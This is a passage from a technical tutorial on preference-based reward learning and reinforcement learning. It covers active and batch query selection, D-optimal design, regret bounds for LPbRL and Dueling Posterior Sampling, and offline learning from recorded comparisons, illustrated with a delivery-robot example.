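Biyik and colleagues note in their 2024 paper that active selection gives more informative data but takes more computing time and allows less parallel work. The learner has to update its distribution and search for a new question after every answer while the person waits. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* reports that this took 79 to 189 seconds per question in simulations, depending on the task.

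The paper's solution is to choose ten questions at once. Simply taking the ten with the highest scores works badly, because they tend to be near-copies of each other. The paper therefore takes the 200 best of 500,000 random pairs and tries three ways of picking ten varied ones, using the distance between difference vectors to measure how similar two questions are:

- Medoid selection groups the 200 into ten clusters and takes the most central question from each.
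- Boundary medoid selection does the same, but only with questions on the outer boundary of the set.
- Successive elimination finds the two most similar questions, drops the less informative one and repeats this until ten are left.

The experiments used six simulated tasks with hand-designed features. Five of them were:

| Task | Features |
|---|---|
| Linear system | The control inputs themselves |
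| Driving | Distance to the nearest lane, speed, heading, distance to other vehicles |
| Lunar lander | Final heading, distance to the pad, total rotation, path length, final vertical speed, flight time |
| Mountain car | Furthest point in each direction, time to reach the flag |
| Swimmer | Horizontal and vertical displacement, total distance |

The sixth was the basket-tossing task described earlier, with throwing distance as a fourth feature. The simulated people made mistakes following a logistic model in the linear system and made none in the other tasks. On the linear system, averaged over ten runs, choosing each question individually needed the fewest questions and choosing at random needed the most. The batch methods fell in between, and successive elimination was the best of them. Choosing questions in batches cut the computing time to between 4 and 6 seconds per question. The paper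 acknowledges that part of this reduction came from choosing among ready-made pairs, whereas the individual method searched the continuous space.

Choosing each question individually worked poorly on the lunar lander and tossing tasks. The paper suggests that the search got stuck on bad questions, and that the batch methods avoided this by sampling widely first. A good criterion is therefore not enough if the learner can't find the questions that score well on it.

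The theoretical guarantee for batches is weak. With batches of size b, successive elimination removes at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that the best adaptive strategy would remove, but only after b × ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For b = 10 and ε = 0.05, that is about 30 times as many. The proof counts only the contribution of the best question in each batch, so the guarantee is a poor guide to typical performance.

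The paper also tested successive elimination on ten people, who answered 150 questions about driving and tossing. About 70 questions were enough for safe and sensible driving, and about 100 for reasonable tossing. Both figures exceed the 50 that Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh thought a user would accept. Most people had similar driving preferences, but one preferred a collision to leaving the road, and another regarded some collisions as near-misses and accepted them to keep up speed. In the tossing task, people disagreed about which basket to aim for, and some were unsure how to compare throws that landed between the baskets, so their estimated utilities were less certain. The study shows that the method can learn different people's preferences, but it doesn't show that the method needs fewer questions than random selection, because there was no comparison group.

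### D-optimal design

Unlike the criteria so far, which require a distribution over w, D-optimal design requires only the design matrix V. This method, from the statistics of planning experiments, chooses comparisons to maximise log det V, the log of the determinant of V. For a given radius, the volume of the confidence ellipsoid is proportional to 1/√(det V), so a larger determinant means a smaller ellipsoid.

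Adding one comparison changes the determinant by a simple rule:

det(V + x xᵀ) = det V × (1 + xᵀV⁻¹x)

The learner should therefore ask the question with the highest uncertainty score xᵀV⁻¹x. For the delivery robot with a regulariser of 1, V starts as the identity matrix, so each score is initially the squared length of x.

| Comparisons so far | det V | Score of B–A | Score of C–A | Score of B–C | Next question |
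|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 | 6 | 2 | B–A |
| B–A | 9 | 0.89 | 2 | 1.56 | C–A |
| B–A, C–A | 27 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.96 | B–C |
| All three | 53 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.49 | B–A |

To check the third row, take the V from the ridge regression example, whose inverse is

| V⁻¹ × 27 | Road | Park | Mud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 11 | 10 | 6 |
| Park | 10 | 14 | 3 |
| Mud | 6 | 3 | 18 |

For B–C, x = (0, 1, −1), so the score is (14 + 18 − 2 × 3)/27 = 26/27 ≈ 0.96. The robot could already estimate the gap between B and C from its first two questions, since (0, 1, −1) is the difference between their vectors. But that estimate would combine two uncertain ones, so the robot gains more from asking about B and C directly than from repeating either question.

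This score does not account for how noisy the answer will be. As in the Laplace approximation, a comparison under the logistic link carries information in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of preferring the first trajectory. At the true utilities, p(1 − p) is 0.197 for C–A, 0.105 for B–A and only 0.045 for B–C, because the person will nearly always choose B over C. The robot can instead weight every comparison by p(1 − p) and reduce the regulariser to 1/4, so that a question with p = 1/2 counts the same as before. The scores then become 0.23 for B–C, 0.56 for B–A and 0.67 for C–A, which reverses the ranking.

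But the robot has to choose a comparison without knowing the true utilities. At the penalised logistic estimate from the first two answers, (0.09, 0.33, −0.43), all three probabilities are between 0.4 and 0.7. The weighted score of B–C is then 0.85, still the highest, so the correction only starts to matter once the robot has a better estimate of the person's utilities.

Ignoring the noise also lets the learner plan a whole batch of questions before the person has answered any, because the unweighted V doesn't depend on the answers.

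### Waiting, selecting and asking in parallel

The 2025 method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues uses this property. It doesn't require known dynamics, only a planner that can find a nearly optimal policy for any given w. It works as follows:

1. Estimate w from the answers so far and find a policy that is nearly optimal for this estimate. This is the reference policy for the next batch.
2. In each round, draw a utility vector at random from a Gaussian around the estimate, with a covariance proportional to V⁻¹, and plan a policy for it. Run this policy and the reference policy once each, and store the pair of trajectories without asking about it.
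3. Add x xᵀ for each stored pair to a provisional matrix W. Keep collecting until det W exceeds its value at the last update by a factor of 1 + C, where C is a constant set in advance.
4. Go back to the V from the last update and select stored pairs greedily, each time adding the one that increases det V the most. Stop when det V reaches det W, or when the number of selected questions reaches the number of stored pairs.
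5. Ask all the selected questions in parallel, then return to the first step.

The random draws in step 2 make the learner try different policies; the next section explains how they affect regret. The waiting rule makes updates increasingly rare. Each update requires the determinant to grow by a fixed factor, and the determinant grows no faster than a power of the number of rounds T, so the number of batches grows no faster than log T.

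Greedy selection is needed because finding the best batch is a hard combinatorial problem. Because log det V has diminishing returns, the greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible value. Finding the best policies to generate the pairs would be even harder. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues point out that maximising the uncertainty score over policies is intractable in general, even with known dynamics, so they draw utility vectors at random instead.

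For the delivery robot, suppose C is large enough for ten pairs to build up, starting from V = I. On a dry day, ten runs of the park policy against the road policy might give eight B–A pairs and two C–A pairs, for which det W = 269. The greedy procedure exceeds this value after nine questions, five about B–A and four about C–A. If the robot can also use known dynamics to construct B–C pairs, it needs only eight. The reduction is small because there are few different questions, but it would be larger if most of the stored pairs were nearly identical.

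In the example, the procedure asks about C against A four times and counts each answer as new evidence. A person who sees the same two trajectories again may just repeat their earlier answer, so the effective number of observations would be lower than V implies. Asking several people once each would avoid this, but only if they have the same utilities.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on Cartpole, a simulated task in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. A program answered the comparisons using the task's built-in reward. The researchers compared three versions of the method: one that asked about every pair immediately, one that waited for a batch and then asked about every pair in it, and one that waited for a batch and then used D-optimal design to select which pairs to ask about. Each version ran ten times with different random seeds,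 for 30 iterations of five trajectory pairs, with C = 1, so that a batch ended when the determinant had doubled.

All three versions performed about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. The version with D-optimal design performed best and needed significantly fewer answers than the other two. It also needed the fewest answers in a second experiment, where the learner only explored during training and was judged on its final policy. In that experiment, the version that asked immediately used at most 150 answers, while ordinary reinforcement learning read the true reward about 4.9 million times. This comparison covers only human effort, because the preference-based versions also ran the simulator many times to train policies on their estimated rewards.

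The experiment shows that the learner can leave out many comparisons on an easy task without losing performance, although a worst-case lower bound, covered in the next section, rules this out in general. The experiment doesn't show that D-optimal design was responsible, because all the other versions used every pair. A random selection of the same size as the D-optimal one might have done just as well.

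## How can the learner act well while it is still learning?

A bad trajectory shown in a simulator only wastes a question, but someone wearing an exoskeleton has to walk with every gait the program tries. Novoseller and colleagues designed Dueling Posterior Sampling for settings in which running a trajectory is as burdensome as getting an opinion on it, so the learner has to behave as well as it can while it is still learning what the person wants.

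### What a comparison costs

In each round, the learner runs two policies, π1 and π2, and the person compares the resulting trajectories. If π* is the best policy, the regret after T rounds is

R = Σ ½ [ (w·φ(π*) − w·φ(π1)) + (w·φ(π*) − w·φ(π2)) ]

where the sum runs over the rounds. Pacchiano and colleagues and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues both use this definition. Novoseller and colleagues leave out the ½ and average over the learner's prior beliefs, which gives the Bayesian regret. In each case the formula uses a policy's expected utility, so bad luck does not count as a mistake. If the delivery robot turns into the park on a dry day and happens to end up in mud, it has no regret.

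A learner that never improves has regret proportional to T. Theorists usually aim for regret that grows like √T. If regret were exactly √T, the learner would lose 10 units in the first 100 rounds and 100 units in the first 10,000, so the average loss per round would fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

Pacchiano and colleagues also measure regret by how far the best policy's probability of beating the learner's policies exceeds one half. They show that if w and all feature vectors have length at most 1, this regret is between 0.13 and 0.5 times the regret in utility. A √T guarantee for one therefore implies a √T guarantee for the other.

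The learner pays for both policies but learns only from the difference between their trajectories. On a dry day, the delivery robot's park policy is worth 1.4 and its road policy 0, which gives three possible rounds:

| Policies run | Utility lost | Chance that the trajectories differ | What the answer can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and park | 0 | 0.32 | Park against mud |
| Park and road | 0.7 | 1 | Road against park, or against park and mud together |
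| Road and road | 1.4 | 0 | Nothing |

Running the road policy twice is the worst choice on both counts, but a greedy learner could end up doing it forever. Suppose the robot compares the park policy with the road policy in the first round, then uses whichever policy looks better for both trajectories in each later round. With probability 0.242, the person prefers the road's trajectory in the first round, which makes the ridge estimate favour the road. Both trajectories in the next round are then A, so the difference vector x is zero and the estimate stays the same. The robot therefore keeps choosing the road and loses 1.4 in every later round.

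This mismatch also complicates the usual proofs. In an ordinary linear bandit problem, the learner picks an option and receives a noisy score for it, so every choice that loses utility also provides information about that option's features. Standard proofs use this to bound the total loss. Novoseller and colleagues found that these techniques do not readily extend to comparisons, where comparing two bad trajectories with similar features loses a lot of utility and provides little information.

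### Running the two most different candidates

For known dynamics, Pacchiano and colleagues propose an algorithm called LPbRL (Logistic Preference-based Reinforcement Learning). It runs two policies that could both be the best and that differ as much as possible. Each round has five steps:

1. Compute the projected estimate w̃ from all the answers so far.
2. Keep a policy π only if w̃·(φ(π) − φ(π′)) + b‖φ(π) − φ(π′)‖ ≥ 0 for every other policy π′. This drops a policy if another one beats it by more than the uncertainty in the estimate.
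3. Among the policies that remain, find the two with the largest distance ‖φ(π1) − φ(π2)‖.
4. Run each of them once and ask the person which trajectory is better.
5. Add the outer product of φ(π1) − φ(π2) with itself to a matrix V̄, which starts as κλ times the identity.

The norms in steps 2 and 3 use the inverse of V̄. This matrix resembles the design matrix V, but it records differences between expected feature vectors instead of observed ones, so the learner needs the dynamics to compute it. The multiplier is

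b = 2κβ + 20BW√(d log(T(1 + 2T)/δ))

with κ, β, B, W, d and δ as in the confidence ellipsoid above.

For the robot, the expected difference between park and road is (−2, 1.8, 0.2). After n rounds with this pair, its norm is about 1/√n. Suppose b is 3, V̄ starts as the identity matrix, and the park's estimated advantage equals its true value of 1.4. After five rounds, the uncertainty is 3 × 0.44 = 1.32, below 1.4, so the robot drops the road policy. From then on it runs the park policy twice in every round and has no further regret.

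b has a second term because the algorithm uses two matrices. The accuracy of w̃ depends on V, since the person judges actual trajectories, but step 2 measures uncertainty with V̄. On average, V grows at least as fast as V̄ in every direction, because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. For example, in the direction (0, 1, −1), each comparison of park with road adds 2.56 to V̄ and an average of 3.2 to V. An unlucky series of trajectories can still leave V smaller than V̄ in some direction, and the second term allows for that.

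Theorem 1 states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≤ 2b √(2Td log(1 + TB/(κd)))

The proof first shows that step 2 always keeps the best policy. The best policy's true utility is at least as high as any other policy's, and the estimated difference is wrong by at most b times the norm, so no other policy's estimated utility can exceed the best policy's by more than that amount.

Take π1, one of the two policies the learner runs. Because π1 passed step 2, its estimated value is at most b‖φ(π*) − φ(π1)‖ below that of π*. The estimate of this gap may be off by up to the same amount, so the true gap is at most 2b‖φ(π*) − φ(π1)‖. Since π* was also available in step 3, the chosen pair must be at least as far apart as π* and π1. The loss from π1 is therefore at most 2b‖φ(π1) − φ(π2)‖, and the same limit holds for π2. The proof thus limits each policy's loss by the difference between the two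 policies, which is what the comparison provides information about.

The remaining step is to bound the sum of these distances over all rounds. As with V, each new pair multiplies the determinant of V̄ by 1 plus the squared distance, and the determinant grows no faster than a power of T. The squared distances therefore sum to at most about 2d times a term logarithmic in T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the distances is at most √T times the square root of that bound.

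Some constants in the published proof need correcting. To guarantee that the best policy survives, b should contain 4κβ instead of 2κβ, and the bound on the squared distances needs a stronger regulariser than the one in the theorem. These corrections do not change how the regret grows with d and T. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the terms that grow fastest with d are κd√T and BWd√T. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that this dependence on d and T is close to the best possible, since lower bounds of order d√T exist for linear bandits.

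The number of states does not appear in the theorem's regret bound, which Pacchiano and colleagues attribute to the known model. The horizon matters only through B, the limit on the length of a trajectory's feature vector. The abstract, however, gives the regret as SHd log(T/δ)√T, which seems to include the number of states. The S is probably a leftover symbol, because in parts of the appendix it stands for the limit on the length of w, which is W in the theorem, and the abstract's other bound writes the number of states as |S|. If so, SH corresponds to WB, and the abstract agrees with the theorem. The bound in the closing discussion contains neither S nor H. The number of states can still matter through d, because using visit counts as features gives one feature for each state-action pair.

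The theorem's value of b, like the confidence ellipsoid, is far too cautious for practical use. For the delivery robot, with κ = 560, δ = 0.05 and T set to a billion, b is about 13,000. The robot would have to compare the park with the road roughly 90 million times before dropping the road, losing 0.7 each time. Pacchiano and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how well the algorithm would do with a smaller b.

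### Why the search over policies is hard

Step 3 of LPbRL is also hard to compute. For a fixed utility vector, value iteration can choose the best action for one state and step at a time. The distance between two expected feature vectors can't be split by state and step in this way, because its square contains products of visit counts from different parts of the episode. So whether another visit to the park makes two policies more different depends on what they do everywhere else.

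Another way to see the difficulty is to write the distance as a maximum over directions:

‖φ(π1) − φ(π2)‖ = the largest value of v·(φ(π1) − φ(π2)) over all v with vᵀV̄v ≤ 1

For a single direction v, ignoring the restriction from step 2, the learner only has to plan twice, to find the best policy for the utilities v and the best policy for −v. But it would have to do this for every direction, and the number of directions needed to cover the space to a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of features. This might be manageable with three features but not with 50. Listing all A^(S×H) deterministic policies is no more practical.

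Schlaginhaufen and colleagues describe the task as maximising a convex function over the visit frequencies that policies can produce. The maximum lies at a corner of this set, and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy. Finding the maximum is harder than finding the minimum, because every downhill path leads to the minimum, while a corner that beats all its neighbours may still be far from the best one.

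Convexity explains the difficulty but does not prove it, since some convex functions are easy to maximise. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2021), who proved that maximising this kind of exploration bonus is intractable even with finitely many states and known transition probabilities. Knowing the dynamics lets the learner compute how much two given policies differ, but does not let it efficiently find the pair that differs most.

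### Drawing two utility vectors

Dueling Posterior Sampling replaces the search with random draws. When the dynamics are known, a round consists of the following steps:

1. Draw two utility vectors independently from the current posterior.
2. Use value iteration to find the best policy for each.
3. Run each policy once and ask the person which trajectory is better.
4. Update the posterior by Bayesian linear regression.

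If the dynamics are unknown, the learner also draws a set of transition probabilities with each utility vector. The approach is a form of Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. If the posterior is exact, the learner chooses each policy with the probability it currently assigns to that policy being the best. It therefore explores widely at first and less as it becomes more certain.

After the delivery robot's first two answers (B over A, then A over C), a draw from the posterior without the extra widening favoured the park 67% of the time. With two independent draws, the robot runs the park policy twice with probability 0.45, the road policy twice with probability 0.11, and one of each with probability 0.44. Its expected loss is 0.46, and it sees two different trajectories with probability 0.59. Unlike the greedy learner, it can't get stuck on the road, because later draws will sometimes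 favour the park.

To analyse the regret, Novoseller and colleagues use the information ratio, which Russo and Van Roy (2016) introduced for Thompson sampling. For the policy π2 in a given round, it is

Γ = (expected utility lost by π2)² / (information gained about which policy is best)

A low ratio means the learner gets a lot of information for the utility it gives up. If the link is linear and the temperature is absorbed into the utilities, this lost utility also equals the drop in the probability of beating π1.

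For example, suppose policies P and Q each have one fixed trajectory. The learner thinks the probability that the person chooses P over Q is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.4. It always runs Q as π1 and draws π2 from its posterior, so π2 is P half the time. Whichever probability is correct, π2 is the worse policy half the time, and the loss is then 0.1, so the expected loss is 0.05. Comparing P with Q provides 0.020 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and comparing Q with itself provides none, so the average is 0.010 nats. The ratio is therefore 0.05²/0.010 = 0.25. If the probabilities were 0.55 and 0.45, the squared loss and the information would both fall to about a quarter, so the ratio would hardly change.

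Bounding the ratio Γ also bounds the regret. If Γ never exceeds some value G, the expected loss in a round is at most √(G × information gained in that round). The information gained over all rounds cannot exceed the entropy of the learner's initial belief about which policy is best. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total expected loss of π2 over T rounds is at most √(G × entropy × T). There are A^(S×H) deterministic policies, so the entropy is at most SH log A.

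Novoseller and colleagues show that Γ is at most SA/2 when the dynamics are known. Russo and Van Roy's reasoning can be adapted to derive this bound. The derivation uses a table with a row for each policy the learner might run as π2 and a column for each policy that might be the best. Each cell holds the change in the predicted answer if the learner learned that the column's policy was the best. With suitable weights, the expected loss is the sum of the diagonal cells, and the information is at least twice the sum of the squares of all the cells. Each cell is a dot product of two vectors with d entries, so the table has rank at most d, and the square of its diagonal sum is at most d times the sum of the squares. Γ is therefore at most d/2, and d is SA when the features are visit counts. The features of π1 appear in every cell but cancel in the diagonal sum, because the possible changes in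 the estimate of w average to zero.

Together, these limits imply that π2 loses at most S√(AHT log A / 2) in expectation, and doubling this to cover both policies gives S√(2AHT log A). Novoseller and colleagues write the rate as S√(2AT log A), with T counting steps instead of rounds. Their result is asymptotic because their algorithm also has to learn the dynamics. They say that with known dynamics the guarantee would hold for any finite number of rounds, at least for π2 when the learner draws π1 from a fixed distribution. The fixed distribution may not be necessary, since the derivation above only requires the two draws to be independent.

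However, the derivation requires the learner to choose each policy with exactly its posterior probability of being the best. Dueling Posterior Sampling draws from a Gaussian widened by β, and even without the widening, a Gaussian is not the exact posterior for yes-or-no answers. The derivation therefore covers an idealised version of the algorithm. The rate also omits the temperature of the linear link, so one has to multiply the regret by c = 18 to express it in the delivery robot's original utilities.

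In her thesis, Novoseller estimated the information ratio in simulations with known dynamics, under conditions closer to the ideal. In 600 runs, the feedback was the difference in utility plus Gaussian noise, for which a Gaussian posterior can be exact. In another 80 runs of 1,000 rounds each, the feedback was preferences, and she approximated the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo. In every run, all the estimates were well below d, the number of state-action pairs.

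These are estimates for particular decision processes, so they cannot establish a limit for all decision processes. The processes were also small. The two that she plots in detail have three states and two or three actions. A ratio below d is also a weaker result than the paper's limit of d/2. The convergence proofs in Appendix B of the thesis cover general processes, but convergence to the best policy implies that the average loss per round approaches zero without showing how quickly.

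### Performance on simulated tasks

Novoseller and colleagues also measured how much reward Dueling Posterior Sampling collected while learning. They used three kinds of task and ran each algorithm 100 times:

| Task | States | Actions | What makes it difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim | 6 | 2 | A small reward is easy to find and draws the learner away from a larger one |
| Random decision processes | 10 | 5 | Most rewards and most transition probabilities are close to zero |
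| Mountain Car | 100 | 3 | The car has to build up momentum by driving back and forth |

In Mountain Car, each state combines one of ten position ranges with one of ten velocity ranges. A program used the hidden rewards to answer the comparisons, with the logistic link at four temperatures and the linear link at one. For RiverSwim and the random processes, the logistic temperatures were 10, 2, 1 and 0.001, the last of which is almost noiseless. For Mountain Car, where total rewards differ more, they were 100, 20, 10 and 0.001.

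The first baseline was Every-Visit Preference Monte Carlo (EPMC), an earlier method that learns from preferences and explores by taking random actions. The second was posterior sampling that received the true numerical reward after every step, which served as an upper limit on what a preference-based learner could achieve.

Dueling Posterior Sampling clearly outperformed EPMC and was competitive with the learner that saw the rewards. It also worked in Mountain Car, although the theory assumes episodes of fixed length and Mountain Car episodes end when the car reaches the hilltop. In RiverSwim, most versions of the algorithm did better with noisier answers (a temperature of 1) than with almost noiseless ones. Novoseller and colleagues explain that accurate answers make it harder for the learner to move on from the small reward. An accurate judge almost always prefers a trajectory that collects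 the small reward to a failed attempt at the larger one, while a noisy judge sometimes prefers the attempt.

The result against EPMC is weak evidence, because that method keeps taking random actions with some probability and was not designed to collect reward while learning. The comparison with the true rewards is stronger evidence, since it shows that the algorithm lost little by learning only from preferences. But the learner had to estimate the dynamics in all three tasks, so the tests don't show how much better it would do if it knew them.

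### Comparing one draw with the previous policy

Randomized Preference Optimization, the 2025 algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, needs only one draw per round. The batch method in the previous section is a variant of it. In the basic version, each round works as follows:

1. Estimate w by maximum likelihood with a limit on its length.
2. Draw a utility vector u from a Gaussian centred on the estimate, with covariance β²V⁻¹.
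3. Find a policy whose utility under u is within 1/√T of the best.
4. Run this policy once, run the previous round's policy once more, and ask the person to compare the trajectories.
5. Add x xᵀ to V.

Every policy except the first and last appears in two successive rounds. Regret counts half the loss of each policy in a pair, so using a policy in two rounds adds about as much regret as using it for both positions in one round. The third step works with any sufficiently accurate planner. With known dynamics and additive features, value iteration can find the exact optimum.

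With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most of order

√(κd³T log³(dT/δ))

This limit holds for every true w within the assumed length, while the Bayesian rate for Dueling Posterior Sampling holds only on average over a prior. The limit also uses the logistic link.

The proof depends on how often a draw is optimistic. A draw is optimistic if the best available improvement over the previous policy is at least as large under the drawn u as under the true w. In an optimistic round, the learner's loss is at most its error in predicting how much the new policy improves on the previous one. That error shrinks as the learner tests the relevant directions. LPbRL and similar methods rely on an intractable search to obtain optimism. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues instead prove that a random draw is optimistic with probability at least 1/(4√(eπ)), or about one in twelve, as long as the true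 w lies in the confidence ellipsoid.

This is because the predicted improvement is a convex function of the utilities. It is largest within the ellipsoid at some point, and any vector at least as far out in that point's direction has a predicted improvement at least as large. A draw lies that far out when a single standard normal variable is at least 1, which has probability 0.159 whatever the number of features. The proof uses a simpler lower bound on this probability.

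The disadvantage of randomising is an extra factor of √d. The confidence ellipsoid has radius β, but a Gaussian draw in d dimensions typically lands about β√d from its centre. With 100 features, a typical draw is ten times as far from the centre as the ellipsoid's edge, so the learner may act on utilities much further from its estimate than is necessary given the data. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues regard the extra factor as inherent to this kind of sampling, but they note that Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025) avoid it for certain classes of linear bandits, under assumptions that do not directly apply to learning from preferences. An earlier randomised method by Wu and Sun (2023) had regret of order d³√(κT) and worked only for linear dynamics.

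Despite the extra √d, the new bound can be smaller than the one for LPbRL, which is of order κd√T. For the delivery robot, κd is 1,680 and √κ × d^(3/2) is 123. The improvement comes from the tighter confidence set that Schlaginhaufen and colleagues use, not from randomising. With an exact search, that set would give a bound of order √κ × d√T.

A second version of the algorithm is for cases where only the final policy matters, for example when the learner can show trajectories in a simulator. It centres the draws on zero instead of the estimate. For the robot, u and −u are then equally likely, so it runs the road policy half the time and loses an average of 0.7 per round, however much it has learned. After the last round, the algorithm plans for the average of all its estimates. The resulting policy loses utility of at most order √(κd³/T), up to logarithms, so halving this bound takes about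 four times as many rounds. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm could have both low regret and a guarantee for its final policy.

The Cartpole experiments replaced the theoretical value of β with 0.01 plus the larger of 1 and log t, where t is the round. The regret guarantee therefore does not apply to these settings, although the good results show that randomised exploration can work on an easy task.

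### How many questions low regret requires

We may also want a low-regret learner to request fewer comparisons, for instance by running some episodes without one. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a lower bound by Sekhari and colleagues (2023) showing that, in the worst case, regret of order √T requires a number of comparisons proportional to T.

With Q answers, the learner can't reliably detect a utility gap much smaller than 1/√Q. If it chooses the wrong policy because of such a gap, it loses about T/√Q over T episodes. Keeping this loss to √T requires Q to be about as large as T.

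Suppose one of two trajectories is better by 0.2, so the person prefers it with probability 0.55. If the learner asks 100 questions and then follows the majority for 10,000 episodes, it will choose the wrong trajectory about 16% of the time. Its expected loss is then about 320, while √T is 100.

The lower bound applies to problems in which the gap is just small enough to go undetected. The delivery robot's gap of 1.4 is large, so about 300 answers would be enough to show that the park policy is better on a dry day. The robot could then follow that policy on any number of later dry days without asking again.

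## How much does knowing the dynamics help?

So far the delivery robot has known how often the park is muddy, but suppose it has to learn this by going there. 300 trips on dry days would let it estimate the mud probability p with a standard error of 0.023. The park policy is worth 2 − 3p, so the error in its estimated value would be about 0.07. After 300 answers, uncertainty about the utilities contributed an error of 0.23. The combined error is 0.24, so knowing the exact probability would only reduce it to 0.23.

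The robot has only one unknown probability and can test it any number of times. Knowing the dynamics should help more when there are many transitions to learn, when trials are dangerous, or when the learner can learn only from old records.

### What an unknown model adds to regret

LPbRL, the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues that runs the two most different candidate policies, has a second version for unknown dynamics. The learner estimates the transition probabilities from the transitions it has seen and uses them to compute expected features. To allow for errors in the estimate, it gives every state-action pair a bonus:

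bonus(s, a) = min(2η, 4η√(U / N(s, a)))

Here N(s, a) is the number of times the learner has taken action a in state s, η bounds the utilities, and U is H log(SA) plus a term that grows extremely slowly with N. A policy's bonus is the expected sum of these terms along its trajectories in the estimated model. With high probability, the true value of a fixed policy exceeds its estimated value by at most this bonus.

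The bonuses change two steps of the algorithm. The learner now drops a policy only if another beats it by more than the uncertainty in the utilities plus both policies' bonuses. When it picks the pair of policies to run, it adds their bonuses to the distance between their expected features. It may therefore run a policy that leads through little-known states even if the comparison would reveal little about w.

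The regret bound gains two terms, which are compared below with the known-model term. The comparison omits constants, logarithms and the limits on the vectors' lengths.

| Source of regret | Any features | Visit counts, d = SA |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown utilities | κd√T | κSA√T |
| Unknown dynamics, first term | H²√(SAdT) | H²SA√T |
| Unknown dynamics, second term | H^(3/2) S√(AdT) | H^(3/2) S^(3/2) A√T |

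All three grow as √T, so having to learn the dynamics raises the regret bound by a factor but doesn't change how it grows with the number of episodes. With visit counts, the utilities account for most of the bound if κ is greater than H² + H^(3/2)√S. For 10 steps and 100 states this sum is 416, which κ exceeds when the largest utility difference is a little over 6. If a tighter analysis replaced κ with √κ, as in the work of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, the difference would have to be about 12. According to these bounds, the dynamics therefore matter most when episodes are long and the person's preferences are weak.

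These are upper limits with large constants (up to 1,024 in the full version of the theorem), so they can't show which part would need more data in practice. The abstract gives smaller terms for the unknown dynamics than the theorem does. The table uses the theorem's terms, which match the proof.

The bonuses are as conservative as the confidence ellipsoid. With δ = 0.05 and the limits used earlier for the robot, the bonus for a step in the park after 100 visits is about 18 units of utility. The standard error of the mud probability after those visits is 0.04, and an error of that size changes the value of the park policy by only 0.12.

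Dueling Posterior Sampling, the algorithm of Novoseller and colleagues, also uses random draws for the dynamics. For each state and action it keeps a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of next-state probabilities is and can be updated by counting. Suppose the robot starts with one imaginary dry trip and one imaginary muddy trip, then makes ten real trips, two of them muddy. The distribution for the probability of mud then has mean 3/12 = 0.25. The robot should switch to the road if that probability exceeds 2/3, but a draw does so with probability only 1/729. Ten answers would leave the utilities much less certain. Scaling up from the standard error after 300 answers, the standard error of the park's advantage would be about 1.3, when the advantage itself is only 1.4.

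The general reason for this difference is that the learner directly observes 2(H − 1) transitions in a pair of H-step trajectories, whereas the person's answer provides a single noisy bit about the difference between two sums. But there may be far more transition probabilities than utilities to learn. In the Mountain Car task, with 100 states and 3 actions, visit counts require 300 utilities, while an unrestricted transition model has 29,700 free probabilities. The transitions out of rarely visited states can then remain poorly known for a long time.

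We can't tell from the asymptotic regret rate for Dueling Posterior Sampling how much having to learn the dynamics slows the algorithm, because the theorem doesn't bound the number of rounds needed before the learned model is good enough for the rate to hold.

### Learning from recorded comparisons

A learner that has only a fixed set of recorded comparisons can't run trials to fill gaps in its knowledge. Zhan and colleagues study this offline problem, first with known and then with unknown dynamics. Their algorithm for known dynamics, FREEHAND, works in three steps:

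1. Find the reward function that makes the recorded answers most likely.
2. Keep every candidate reward whose log-likelihood is within a set margin of that maximum.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the candidate least favourable to it.

In the third step, the learner measures a policy by how much better it does than some reference behaviour, usually the one that produced one side of the recorded comparisons:

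maximise over π: min over r of [ J(π; r) − J(reference; r) ]

J(π; r) is the average reward of π under r, and computing it requires the transition probabilities. The learner subtracts the reference because it can learn only differences between trajectories from comparisons. Zhan and colleagues note that this last step is computationally hard in general and suggest a practical version that replaces the limit on the candidates with a penalty.

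Suppose the delivery robot's records contain only comparisons of B with A, which show that a park step is worth 1 more than a road step but give no information about mud. If the robot assumes a mud step could be worth anything from −10 to 10 relative to road, then on a dry day the park policy is worth 1.8 − 2 = −0.2 in the worst case. The robot stays on the road and gives up 1.4. After rain, the worst case is 1.2 − 8 = −6.8, so the robot correctly stays on the road again. The learner in the earlier example, which planned with its best estimate after seeing only dry parks, went into the mud and lost 0.4. A few comparisons of C with A would remove most of the robot's caution. If they narrowed the value of mud to between −4 and −1, the park would be worth at least 1.0 on a dry day, and the robot would go there.

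How much a set of records can teach depends on its coverage of the policy the learner hopes to match, called the target policy. For linear utilities, let e be the error in a candidate utility vector. The coverage coefficient is

C = the largest value, over the candidates, of e·(φ(target) − φ(reference)) / √(average of (e·x)² over the recorded comparisons)

or zero if this is negative. The numerator is the error in the target's advantage over the reference, and the denominator measures how clearly the error shows up in the records. C is large if an error could matter a lot for the target policy while hardly affecting the recorded answers.

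For the robot, suppose the target is the park policy on a dry day, the reference is the road, and every recorded comparison is against A. If the set of candidates is unrestricted, C depends on the other trajectory as follows.

| Trajectories compared with A | C | Data needed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 80% B, 20% C | 1 | 1 |
| 99% B, 1% C | 2.16 | 4.6 |
| B only | infinite | no amount is enough |

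Even a few muddy trajectories help a lot, because the park policy involves little mud on a dry day.

With N comparisons, the policy that FREEHAND finds is worse than the target by at most an amount of order Cκ√(d/N), up to logarithmic factors. The data have to cover only the target, not every policy the learner might consider. If the target is the reference behaviour that produced the data, C is zero, so with high probability the chosen policy is at least as good as that behaviour.

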